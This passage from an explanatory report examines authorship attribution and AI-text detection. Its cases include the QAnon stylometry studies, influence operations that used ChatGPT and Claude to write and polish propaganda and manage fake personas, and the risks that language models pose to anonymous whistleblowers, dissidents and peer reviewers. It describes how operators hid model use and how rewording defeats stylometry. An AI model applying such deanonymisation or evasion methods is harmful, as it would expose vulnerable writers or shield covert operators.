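The winner's balanced accuracy means an average error rate of 17.6%, far too high to justify accusing anyone. The sixth-placed entry detected its watermarks nearly as well but kept hardly any of the original wording. This barely lowered its score, because similarity of meaning was high for every entry. A politician who wanted to authenticate a speech would presumably object to having it reworded so heavily.

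At least two of the ranked teams hid their marks in the choice of synonyms, according to the talk titles in PAN's *Shared Tasks*. A program can swap only a limited number of words in a finished speech without changing the meaning, which leaves little room for a signal. A provider has much more room if it adds the watermark while its model is generating the text, so these scores probably understate how well such a watermark can work.

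### The provider's own records

A company that stores what its model wrote can search its records for a text. A match on a long passage can identify the exact model, time and account without any inference from style. Distillation doesn't cause false matches, because a text by Kimi K3 won't be in Anthropic's records however much it sounds like Claude. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the classifiers had only the text, so ForgePrint's success isn't evidence that searching records would fail.

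A company's saved chatbot conversations don't always show whether its model wrote a text. If a person rewords the chatbot's text afterward, a search for exact phrases may find nothing. A match can also mislead, since the person may have pasted in their own letter and asked only for spelling corrections, so an investigator needs to see the request as well as the reply. The company may have deleted the conversation, and keeping every conversation in case of a later investigation means storing a great deal of private material. Outsiders usually have to trust the company's account of what it found.

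None of this helps with a model that people download and run on their own computers. The developer has no record of what it wrote, and the user can leave out any watermark that depends on how the software picks words. Some researchers make the watermark harder to leave out by training it into the model itself. Without a watermark, style is the main evidence left in the text. Many of these models come from the eight laboratories that even Fable 5.2 named correctly only 35% of the time.

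## What does this mean for tracing influence operations?

Influence operations are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shape opinion, often through many false accounts or websites. Investigators usually start by asking who registered the websites and when, where the people who run a page log in from, which accounts always post together, and who paid. Writing style is another clue, though rarely the first they examine, and language models have changed how useful it is.

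OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, gives examples of evidence that doesn't depend on writing style. One operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, partly through Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. The pages were all registered on the same two days in October 2025, and the four that displayed their managers' locations listed only Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. In another operation, African news sites ran articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's research records, and his photograph also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's old profile. OpenAI began the Godsin investigation after a tip from Meta, which can see information about Facebook pages that the public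 can't.

### Who wrote as Q?

The best-documented use of stylometry on anonymous political posts concerns QAnon, a movement whose followers believed that Donald Trump was fighting a secret elite of child abusers. It grew around nearly 5,000 short posts signed "Q", which appeared from October 2017 to late 2020, first on the message board 4chan and then on 8chan (later 8kun). Followers believed Q was a senior official. Journalists suspected that people who ran the boards or promoted the posts had written them, and two teams of researchers tested this.

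Cafiero and Camps (2023), in *Who could be behind QAnon?*, compared Q's posts with writing by 13 people, including early promoters of Q, the owner of 8chan, his son Ron Watkins (who ran the site's technology), and Trump and several of his relatives and associates. Q wrote in clipped questions with few function words, and sentence length was useless for comparison, so they counted three-character sequences instead. They first removed quotations, because several candidates quoted Q or Trump. To find these, a program flagged any two sentences that shared at least half of their word pairs, and a person checked each match.

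They then trained a classifier for each candidate to separate that person's 1,000-word samples from everyone else's. When they held back one sample at a time and trained on the rest, the classifiers identified the right author for 98% of 282 samples. They moved a 1,000-word window through Q's posts in date order, 200 words at a time, and scored each window with every classifier. This technique, called rolling stylometry, can show where one author takes over from another.

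For most windows, Ron Watkins scored highest by a wide margin. The classifier for Watkins relied on habits such as writing "anybody" and avoiding words that begin with "th". For the earliest posts, on 4chan, Paul Furber scored highest. He is a South African software developer and journalist who was among the first to promote Q. Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, also had brief peaks, but the researchers attributed these to shared vocabulary, since Flynn's few texts were full of "God", "almighty" and "liberty".

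The result for Furber depended on which of his writings the researchers used. His early lead disappeared in a smaller, more controlled collection that left out books, interviews and candidates with little text. The researchers trust the larger collection more for him because without his book, his most distinctive sequences came from swear words and racist insults rather than ordinary grammar. This is reasonable, but they chose between the two collections after seeing the results. The book is also a 2021 memoir about Q, so Furber wrote it after years of reading the posts.

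In *QAnon* (2021), the Swiss company OrphAnalytics used a simpler method on six candidates. It cut all the texts into stretches of about 5,000 characters, counted the three-character sequences in each, and matched each stretch to the candidate with the closest average profile. It correctly matched 155 of 167 stretches (93%) written by the candidates themselves. The table shows how it matched Q's posts.

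| Q's posts | Stretches | Closest to Watkins | Closest to Furber | Closest to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 December 2017, all text | 16 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| To 1 December 2017, questions only | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Later, all text | 116 | 113 | 0 | 3 |
| Later, questions only | 37 | 37 | 0 | 0 |

The later posts, which make up almost nine-tenths of the text, match Watkins in every version of the analysis. The early posts don't clearly match anyone. Furber is the closest match only when the program analyzes questions alone, and it had fewer than 9,000 characters of his questions to train on. OrphAnalytics thinks several people probably wrote the early posts together, but says their author may not be among the six candidates.

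Both men deny being Q. In a *New York Times* story that the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser* reprinted as *Who is behind QAnon?*, Furber did not dispute the resemblance but said that Q's posts had changed how he wrote. Linguists called this implausible, and the researchers pointed out that they had included his tweets from the first days of Q. Gerald McMenamin, a forensic linguist, doubted that software could separate a writer's own habits from the voice that Q put on. The researchers answered that they had also compared samples of a single type, mostly tweets. That makes the candidates' samples more like one another but no more like Q's posts. In Cafiero and Camps's paper, Furber's lead disappears in the collection that most closely fits that description. The accuracy figures of 98% and 93% don't resolve McMenamin's doubt either, because they measure how well the programs tell the candidates'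 ordinary writing apart.

Juola, who had identified Rowling, was persuaded mainly because two analyses he considered independent showed the same pattern. They were not fully independent, since the teams shared text samples and both counted three-character sequences. Their results match closely on Watkins but only loosely on Furber.

Other evidence points to Watkins. Q stopped posting while 8chan was offline from August to November 2019, and the posts ended around the time Watkins resigned from the site. In an HBO documentary he seemed to admit to writing as Q, then took it back. But an administrator could have known Q without being Q. Pictures that Q posted complicate the idea of two authors, because they came from one camera throughout and mostly from one time zone in Asia, although whoever took the pictures need not have written the words. Cafiero and Camps say their conclusion holds only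 if Q is among their candidates.

The researchers had advantages that are rare in tracing influence operations. Reporters had supplied a shortlist of candidates, Q had left more than 100,000 words, Watkins and Furber had each left tens of thousands, and the posts were written before chatbots could have reworded them. Investigators would have none of these advantages against an operation run by hired staff whose own writing nobody has collected.

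### How operators use language models

Some operators use language models to write propaganda. In another case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, in line with the accounts' follower counts.

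Other operations use models to polish text. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles in online publications under the names of seven invented authors and used ChatGPT to revise the English. Models can also help run the accounts. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* reports on a service, apparently run for profit, that used Claude to manage more than 100 false personas. Its clients' messages supported or undermined European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests.

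Influence operators use language models for a surprising amount of office work. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI mostly saw the operators writing reports to a superior, not campaign material. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

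### The traces that exposed them

OpenAI's February 2026 report shows no published post containing a chatbot's own reply, such as a refusal, which is the mistake people most expect. The closest example comes from operators trying to hide their use of ChatGPT. They sometimes removed the long dashes that many readers associate with it, and in one article on a Ghanaian news site this left a garbled sentence. Anyone could notice the error, but only OpenAI had the original to compare it with.

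Someone reading the six tweets on X would have seen six accounts that shared an opinion, which is common. OpenAI could match each tweet word for word to a reply that one user had received, which is nearly proof that the accounts shared a supplier, but it could not establish how the tweets got from that user to the accounts.

Operators' reports to their bosses revealed even more. One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for this rare phrase and found it on several platforms, in posts that its models had not written. One X account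 that used the phrase had earlier insulted a Chinese dissident whom the user also described harassing, which linked the two campaigns.

In this case, a repeated phrase was more useful than a style comparison would have been. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the users behind a set of invented American and Chinese immigrant personas had ChatGPT edit work reports that revealed the precautions they took to avoid exposure.

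### What rewriting removes and what it adds

Rewording by a language model removes many of the mistakes that a foreign writer makes. The clearest example is an operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, built around a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. Its operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any sign of this in the English posts. But most of the text on the institute's website didn't come from ChatGPT, and that text still showed signs of Russian. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) cites an article on "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the German government known as the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours. "Svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light", and a literal translation had evidently left the word in place.

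A clue like this is never proof, since other Slavic languages also use the word and a forger could plant it. But it suggested where to look, and a good language model would have removed the clue by translating the word correctly.

Rewording also hides the writing habits that one person repeats across accounts. If one employee writes as a retired nurse in Ohio and as a student in Texas, both accounts may overuse "frankly" or put a space before question marks. A program could use such habits to link the accounts. Once a model has reworded every post, much of that evidence is gone, though an analyst may recover some of it by pooling many posts from each account.

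Accounts written with the same language model share its habits, but these are much weaker evidence of a common operator because so many people use the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two accounts have a one in a thousand chance of having the same operator, and that an operator who uses Claude for one account uses it for the other 95% of the time. Suppose also that 30% of unrelated accounts on the subject use Claude. Finding Claude's style in both accounts then multiplies the odds of a shared operator by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3, which raises the probability to only 0.3%. If the accounts instead share an odd phrase that the operator would also reuse 95% of the time, but that only one unrelated account in 10,000 would use, the odds grow 9,500-fold and the probability rises to about 90%. The phrase stops being good evidence once ordinary users start to copy it.

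The model's style is more useful when combined with other clues. Forty accounts that all write like the same model are much more suspicious if they were also opened in the same week and post only about one court case. Even then, investigators can't tell from the style who is using the model, and a rival could have posts reworded to resemble another company's model.

Rewording text with a language model doesn't affect evidence such as the hours its user works, which accounts post a link first, or the campaign's goals. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes users whose activity matched office hours in mainland China.

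### Three separate claims

An analyst may show that some accounts belong together, that a machine wrote their posts, or that a particular state or firm is responsible. Each claim needs its own evidence, but in public arguments about influence operations, people often treat the three as one.

| Claim | Strongest evidence | What style can add |
|---|---|---|
| These accounts are linked | Shared logins, pages registered together, posts from one prompt | A writer's habits, if nobody has reworded the posts |
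| A machine wrote this text | The provider's records or a watermark | A detector's verdict, which is weaker on short posts |
| This state or firm is responsible | Payments, staff records, internal reports, witnesses | Very little beyond hints about a writer's first language |

The Russian operation in Latin America shows that identifying who wrote a text may not reveal who ran the operation. The operators appear to have used an invented manager to control their front, a research centre on the Indian diaspora. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves, without knowing whom they worked for. An AI-text detector could have correctly labelled this research human, and a stylometric program could have correctly traced it to those employees,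 but neither would have identified the Russians. Publishing the employees' names as the culprits would have harmed people who had been deceived.

Machine-written posts are not a reliable sign of a false account. Many ordinary people use a chatbot to tidy up their comments, especially when writing in a second language, so a platform-wide search for machine text would mostly find these people.

Knowing where an operation's users are also doesn't establish who is responsible for it. OpenAI says that the accounts promoting the Burke Institute "very likely originated in Russia", which describes where the users were. It also found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they, the institute and the Russian users were connected. In the Rudnev case, OpenAI connected the users in Pakistan to a for-hire actor. When a contractor does the writing,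 the writing style and logins point to the contractor, and investigators need evidence of payments or messages to identify the client.

### Does generated text defeat attribution?

When a language model writes the posts, stylometry is much less useful to investigators who have only the published text. Generated text lacks the errors a foreign writer would make and many of the writer's personal habits. If the posts still resemble a particular person's writing, somebody may have imitated that person on purpose.

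The companies that run language models now have evidence that used to stay on an operator's own computer, because some operators' drafts, instructions and progress reports pass through OpenAI or Anthropic. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russians' updates to their bosses gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over eight months, and includes influence operations as one of seven categories of harm.

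The published cases so far suggest that language models leave new evidence, but they include only operators who used a hosted service and were noticed by the company running it. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that can run on an operator's own computers, where no American company keeps a record. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back to have a report edited. An operator who used a local model for everything would leave outsiders with only the posts, accounts and websites, and the posts would reveal less about their author than they did in Q's time.

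Outsiders can check only part of what the companies publish. The reports include screenshots and some public links, but not the full set of prompts or an error rate for the matching. They also rely on what operators told their superiors, which the operators had reason to exaggerate. Outsiders can sometimes confirm a claim independently. The Burke Institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, and according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, none of them had heard of the institute.

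There seems to be no public test of how well stylometry links the accounts of a known operation after a model has reworded their posts. A company could run one with data it already has, because it knows which accounts received text from the same user. It could give outside researchers the public posts and count how many of the links they recover. The Iranian operation would suit such a test because its seven bylines cover almost 100 articles, far more text per supposed author than most false accounts produce.

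## What does this mean for dissidents and other anonymous writers?

An anonymous writer usually needs to hide from particular people, not from everyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls anonymity relational, because one person may know enough to identify a speaker while another doesn't. A newspaper's readers may have no idea who wrote a leaked letter, but a manager may recognise an incident in it that only four people saw. The risk of being identified depends on who is looking, what writing of known authorship they can compare with the text, and how many people could have written it.

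### Who is looking, and with what

| Writer | Who may be looking | Known writing they can use | Possible authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissident | A security service | Posts under the writer's real name, seized or intercepted messages | Millions, or a few dozen if phone or travel records narrow the search |
| Whistleblower | The employer | Years of e-mails and reports | Everyone who knew the facts |
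| Pseudonymous poster | A harasser, a former partner, an employer | Whatever the poster has published under a real name | Anyone who writes online |
| Peer reviewer | The author of a rejected paper | The reviewer's own papers | A few dozen specialists |

Anonymous writers are easiest for their employers to identify. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) says that a style comparison needs several thousand words of known writing from each candidate and usually several hundred words of the disputed text. Many office workers write several thousand words of e-mail in a few weeks, and a detailed complaint can run to several hundred.

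Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use their methods to find dissidents, journalists and activists. They also expect interest from advertisers, from fraudsters who tailor scams to their victims, and from hostile groups that want to befriend important employees. Running their web-searching agent on 10,000 accounts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000, at $1 to $4 per account. A security service has more money than that and can also order platforms to hand over records.

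A harasser with no samples of a poster's writing may still be able to identify them using a language model that was trained on some. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished 150-word passages of her own, and it named her every time. Semafor's Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book, though the model may have memorised the book. Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, the blogger Mills, who has kept a Tumblr for over ten years, expects to stay unidentified even after a month of daily anonymous posts. Mills has not tested this, and newer models can identify more people.

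Peer review is also hard to keep anonymous because few people are qualified to review any given paper. Blind review was already unreliable before language models. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Hill and Provost identified who wrote a paper 40 to 45% of the time from its citations alone. Reviewers now face the same risk. The philosopher Justin Weinberg notes in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (2026) that the academics who choose to sign their reviews are mostly senior and secure. Models also name senior academics most easily. Given ordinary reviews by Desai and colleagues' six private reviewers, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior about three times as often as the other four. So for now, the reviewers most exposed to a model working from memory tend to be those with the most secure jobs. But an author who suspects five people may still be able to identify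 a junior reviewer by comparing the review with each person's papers.

### Twelve readers or fifty thousand employees

Suppose an anonymous letter quotes an internal document, and a program finds that the letter's style matches one employee's e-mails. Suppose also that such a match is ten times as likely if that employee wrote the letter as if somebody else did. The table shows how likely the employee is to be the author given the match, assuming that before the comparison everyone in the group was equally likely to have written the letter.

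| People who could have written the letter | Odds before the match | Odds after the match | Probability that the matched employee wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 employees | 1 to 49,999 | 10 to 49,999 | 0.02% |
| 200 who received the document | 1 to 199 | 10 to 199 | 5% |
| 12 who saw the document | 1 to 11 | 10 to 11 | 48% |

Being on the list of readers multiplies the odds that someone is the leaker by about 4,500, while a style match multiplies them by ten. A leaker is therefore much safer if many people have seen the document before it leaks.

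At 48%, the matched employee is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. A court could not convict on that, but an employer needs less proof to read the employee's messages, call them in for an interview or pass them over for promotion.

*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* works through a case based on a real dispute. A current or former employee of Machine Zone, a Californian mobile games company, criticised it anonymously on the employer-review site Glassdoor. The company sued the unknown reviewer but did not use stylometry. To illustrate what might have happened if it had, the survey uses texts by 17 volunteers, each with about 6,500 words of earlier writing. A simple program that counts function words ranked the right person first and gave them a probability of 18%, compared with 6% for a random guess. If the 18% is accurate, the person at the top of the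 list is innocent about four times out of five, which a company that looked only at the ranking could miss.

### Who style analysis has found, rightly and wrongly

The best-known successes involve published authors. Investigators used linguistic analysis to expose the journalist Joe Klein as the author of *Primary Colors*, an anonymous 1996 novel about American politics, and Juola's analysis helped to expose Rowling. Few documented cases involve a state, and two of those went wrong.

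In September 2018 the *New York Times* published an anonymous column by a senior official in the Trump administration, who later wrote the book *A Warning*. Sperry (2020) reported in RealClearInvestigations that White House investigators had concluded from writing samples that the author was Victoria Coates, a deputy national security adviser. They did not share their analysis, so Sperry made a similar comparison and found that Coates and the anonymous author both liked "clear-eyed", "albeit", "robust" and "lament", and had both used the word "sextant". Sperry thought the similarities were too many to be a coincidence. In October 2020 Miles Taylor, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, said that he was the author, and the newspaper and the book's publisher confirmed it.

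Sperry listed only matches and gave no figures for how often other officials used the same words. Any two people who write books about foreign policy will share hundreds of fairly uncommon words, so a search for matches will find them even when the authors are different. The impostors method guards against this by comparing the text with other people's writing as well.

Coates lost her White House post, although it isn't clear how much the style comparison contributed. Colvin (2020), in *Amid ‘Anonymous’ fallout, National Security Council adviser reassigned*, reported her move in February 2020. Citing Politico, The Independent's *Top Trump adviser had colleague exiled from White House* describes an unsigned 15-page memo from December 2019, which three sources attributed to the trade adviser Peter Navarro. The memo didn't name Coates but described Anonymous as a woman with several children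 and an expert on the Middle East. One official said Coates lost her job because of the memo.

In the German case, police were trying to find out who wrote the texts of the *militante gruppe*, which had claimed responsibility for arson attacks. In *Don't Use the G-Word*, an appeal on behalf of the accused, Eick (2007) says that police searched the web for similar writing and found a 1998 article on the Kosovo war by a political scientist. It shared nine terms with a text that the group wrote in 2004, including "draconic", "Marxist-Leninist" and "political practice". Police then watched the political scientist around the clock and extended the surveillance to acquaintances. Yet the police's own forensic institute had found no meaningful match between the two texts and gave the link the lowest rating on a six-point scale.

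One of the acquaintances was Andrej Holm, a sociologist who studied gentrification. Police arrested him in the summer of 2007, and he spent about three weeks in jail. Prosecutors cited a meeting with one of three men accused of trying to burn army vehicles. They also cited Holm's repeated use of words such as "gentrification" and "inequality", according to Education International's *EI protests against arrest of German academic* (2007). Eick says that the police never commissioned a comparison of Holm's writing with the group's. The Nation's *German GWOT Misfire* adds that prosecutors cited as evidence against another academic, Matthias B., his ability to write "sophisticated texts" and his access to a research library. *German Court Says Professor Was Wrongly Arrested Under Terrorism Statute* reports that Germany's highest court later overturned Holm's arrest warrant. The investigation of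 Holm ended in 2010 for lack of evidence.

In both cases, the investigators or reporters relied largely on words that reflect a person's subject or profession. A sociologist of gentrification will write "gentrification" often, but so will activists who oppose it. Mosteller and Wallace avoided such words in the 1960s for this reason. Language models can make a similar mistake because they freely use what a text is about, as well as its style. Mills describes a case in which a model seemed to mistake the kind of writer found in Piper's niche for Piper herself.

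Both cases come from democracies, where courts and reporters could expose the error. They are not evidence of how often authoritarian governments use stylometry or how well it works for them, and a security service that found a critic this way would have little reason to say so. It may also have easier ways to identify critics. Lermen and colleagues describe researchers who recovered the IP addresses behind 66% of posts on an anonymous economics forum by exploiting the way the site generated usernames, which rewording the posts would not have prevented.

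### Where the rewriting happens

Rewriting text with a language model offers partial protection, but it matters where the model runs. A company that runs a chatbot may keep both the original and the reworded version, along with the user's account details. This record is much stronger evidence than style, as OpenAI's matching of the propaganda tweets showed. An opponent who gets the record through a court order, a data breach or an employee of the company doesn't need stylometry.

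To protect the confidential conference reviews, Desai and colleagues sent only the text, with no names or other identifying details. They used DeepSeek's model only through hosts that retain no data, and ran the other models through paid services whose terms exclude such texts from training. Those terms may not prevent storage, since a company can keep a copy of a text without training on it.

Writers can avoid leaving a record with a provider by running a model on a computer they own, not one that belongs to their employer. But the best models run only on their makers' servers, and many of the better downloadable ones are too big for an ordinary laptop. Li and colleagues reworded students' posts with a 72-billion-parameter model that a university can run on its own machines. A much smaller model was good enough to summarise the posts, but for one step they sent the posts to an OpenAI model,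 with their ethics board's permission. Small models can hide an author's style, but they tend to lose more of the meaning, so people with the most to fear from a provider's records may have to use weaker models.

Round-trip translation also works offline. In the Glassdoor example, it moved the true author from first place to third out of 17. That would probably protect the author if the company accused only the top name, but not if it interviewed the top three. This was only one text, so the result could easily differ for another writer.

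### Changing what the text says

Rewording a text keeps its facts, which may identify the writer. Any language model would correct the missing word in the Machine Zone review's phrase "a total value 3 billion dollars". But a paraphrase would keep the review's statement that the chief executive had announced an investment in July 2014 and had not mentioned it again a year later, and its complaint that some teams had much more work than others. These details suggest when the writer worked there and perhaps on which team.

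The details that identify a whistleblower are often the ones that make a complaint worth investigating, so removing them can weaken it. "One nurse had 30 patients on the night of 3 March" points to a handful of people on that shift, but an inspector can check it. "Night shifts are often short-staffed" could come from anyone in the hospital and gives the inspector almost nothing to check. A writer who trusts a regulator or journalist can give them the details privately and publish only the general complaint.

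Li and colleagues stress that their method does not remove personal information, so institutions must do that separately. Lermen and colleagues cite research showing that contextual details can reveal sensitive facts about people even after the explicit identifiers are gone.

### Publishing less and deleting old posts

Models mainly recognise people who have published a lot, so publishing less under a real name makes a writer harder for a model to name from memory. Many of the people at risk can't do this, because academics and journalists have to publish for their careers, and anyone who already has a large body of public work can't undo it. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes Piper's view that current tools can probably identify any anonymous writer who also has a large body of work under their own name, unless they have kept the style of one account out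 of the other for years. Claude also named Piper as the author of a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, so age alone doesn't make writing safe.

Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts doesn't change models that have already learned from them. Deletion might keep the posts out of future models, unless the training data includes an archived copy. It also makes the posts harder to find by searching the live web. If an anonymous account has run for years, deleting its posts may help more than deleting posts under the writer's real name, because each anonymous post gives an opponent more evidence. But opponents may have saved copies, and deleting posts meant to inform the public defeats their purpose.

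### What disguise costs the writer

One drawback of paraphrasing is that the writer's voice can be lost. In an example from Li and colleagues, the paraphrasing method DP-Prompt added capital letters to a student's casual post and made it more formal. Such changes hardly matter in a report about faulty brakes, but they matter a great deal to a satirist whose readers come for the jokes, or to a survivor of abuse who wants to tell the story in her own words.

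Disguising a text with a language model can also make the writer less credible. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised about four in five reworded human texts as machine prose, so a newspaper or regulator that ignored every letter Fable flagged would reject most genuine complaints reworded by a model. A more careful reader could also ask whether the ideas look human, which Fable judged more reliably. The stigma may fade as more people use chatbots for ordinary writing. Pangram labelled about half of the signed journal reviews that Desai and colleagues collected as machine-written, so a reworded review would hardly stand out among them.

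Less is known about whether language models can hide the style of people who write in languages other than English. Li and colleagues tested their method on three English collections, and most of the other rewriting experiments also used English. A Tigrinya-speaking dissident can't tell from them whether a model would hide her style or just make her sound foreign. Attribution programs did worse in some languages in the AuthBench tests, which may help her. But her government may have far more Tigrinya text than any researcher does, and could use it to build a better program.

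### Harassers and fraudsters

The same protections also benefit people who send threats or run scams. After an attack on the Australian member of parliament Helen Haines in October 2026, the economist Saul Eslake called for platforms, news sites and forums to obtain and publish commenters' real names (Eslake (2026), in *We should tear down the veil of pusillanimous anonymity*). He argues that anonymity lets people post abuse they would never put their names to, and says that newspapers stopped printing unsigned letters decades ago.

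The argument for publishing everyone's name is serious, especially for people who face daily abuse from accounts they can't trace. But doing so would also expose whistleblowers and dissidents. It would give language models more writing with real names attached, making it easier to identify the same people where they still write anonymously.

The survey on defences acknowledges that harassers and criminals can use tools for hiding style, but argues that people shouldn't overstate the problem because much of stylometry serves forensic work. This is only partly reassuring, because a tool that hides a whistleblower from her employer can also hide a stalker from the police. Language models don't make up for this by exposing the worst offenders, since a stalker who has published nothing under his own name is among the hardest people for a model to identify, while a columnist with a secret account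 is among the easiest.

As a middle course, a platform can know who its users are but reveal a name only when a court orders it. In the Machine Zone case, Glassdoor refused to identify the reviewer, a trial court ordered it to cooperate, and an appeal court reversed the order, holding that a website operator may assert its anonymous users' right to free speech. A court weighing a harassment victim's request in the same way could order the platform to identify the harasser. But a company that can use stylometry to identify a reviewer from the review itself doesn't need a subpoena, so no judge considers whether it should have the name.

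### What platforms, conferences and model providers can do

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast outsiders can collect users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. These measures would make it harder to search a whole forum, but they wouldn't stop someone from pasting one post into a chatbot.

Desai and colleagues propose that model providers monitor for attempts to identify people, or have their models refuse such requests more often. But a blanket refusal would also deny help to a victim trying to find out who is threatening her, or a historian studying unsigned pamphlets. It also wouldn't cover models that people run on their own computers. The one downloadable model in Desai and colleagues' test was poor at naming authors, but later ones may be better.

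Conferences could stop publishing lists of their reviewers, or name only those who opt in. ICML let reviewers keep their names off its 2020 list, but the people who wrote most of the reviews were still on it. Publishing the list gives people credit for unpaid work, which they would lose if it were dropped. Weinberg doubts that many more reviewers will agree to sign their reviews, or that academics will be content to rely on authors to restrain their curiosity. Weinberg also raises the possibility of alternatives to peer review, such as crowd-sourced assessment, and of greater use of AI reviewers. In one experiment on quantitative social science papers, the researchers reported that AI reviews were better than those by well-paid human experts "by every measure we could construct".

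A commenter on Weinberg's article was less worried, arguing that blind review in philosophy already relies partly on honour. Reviewers could nearly always find out who wrote a paper but often choose not to look. Authors may be less restrained, since a rejection gives them a stronger motive to identify the reviewer.
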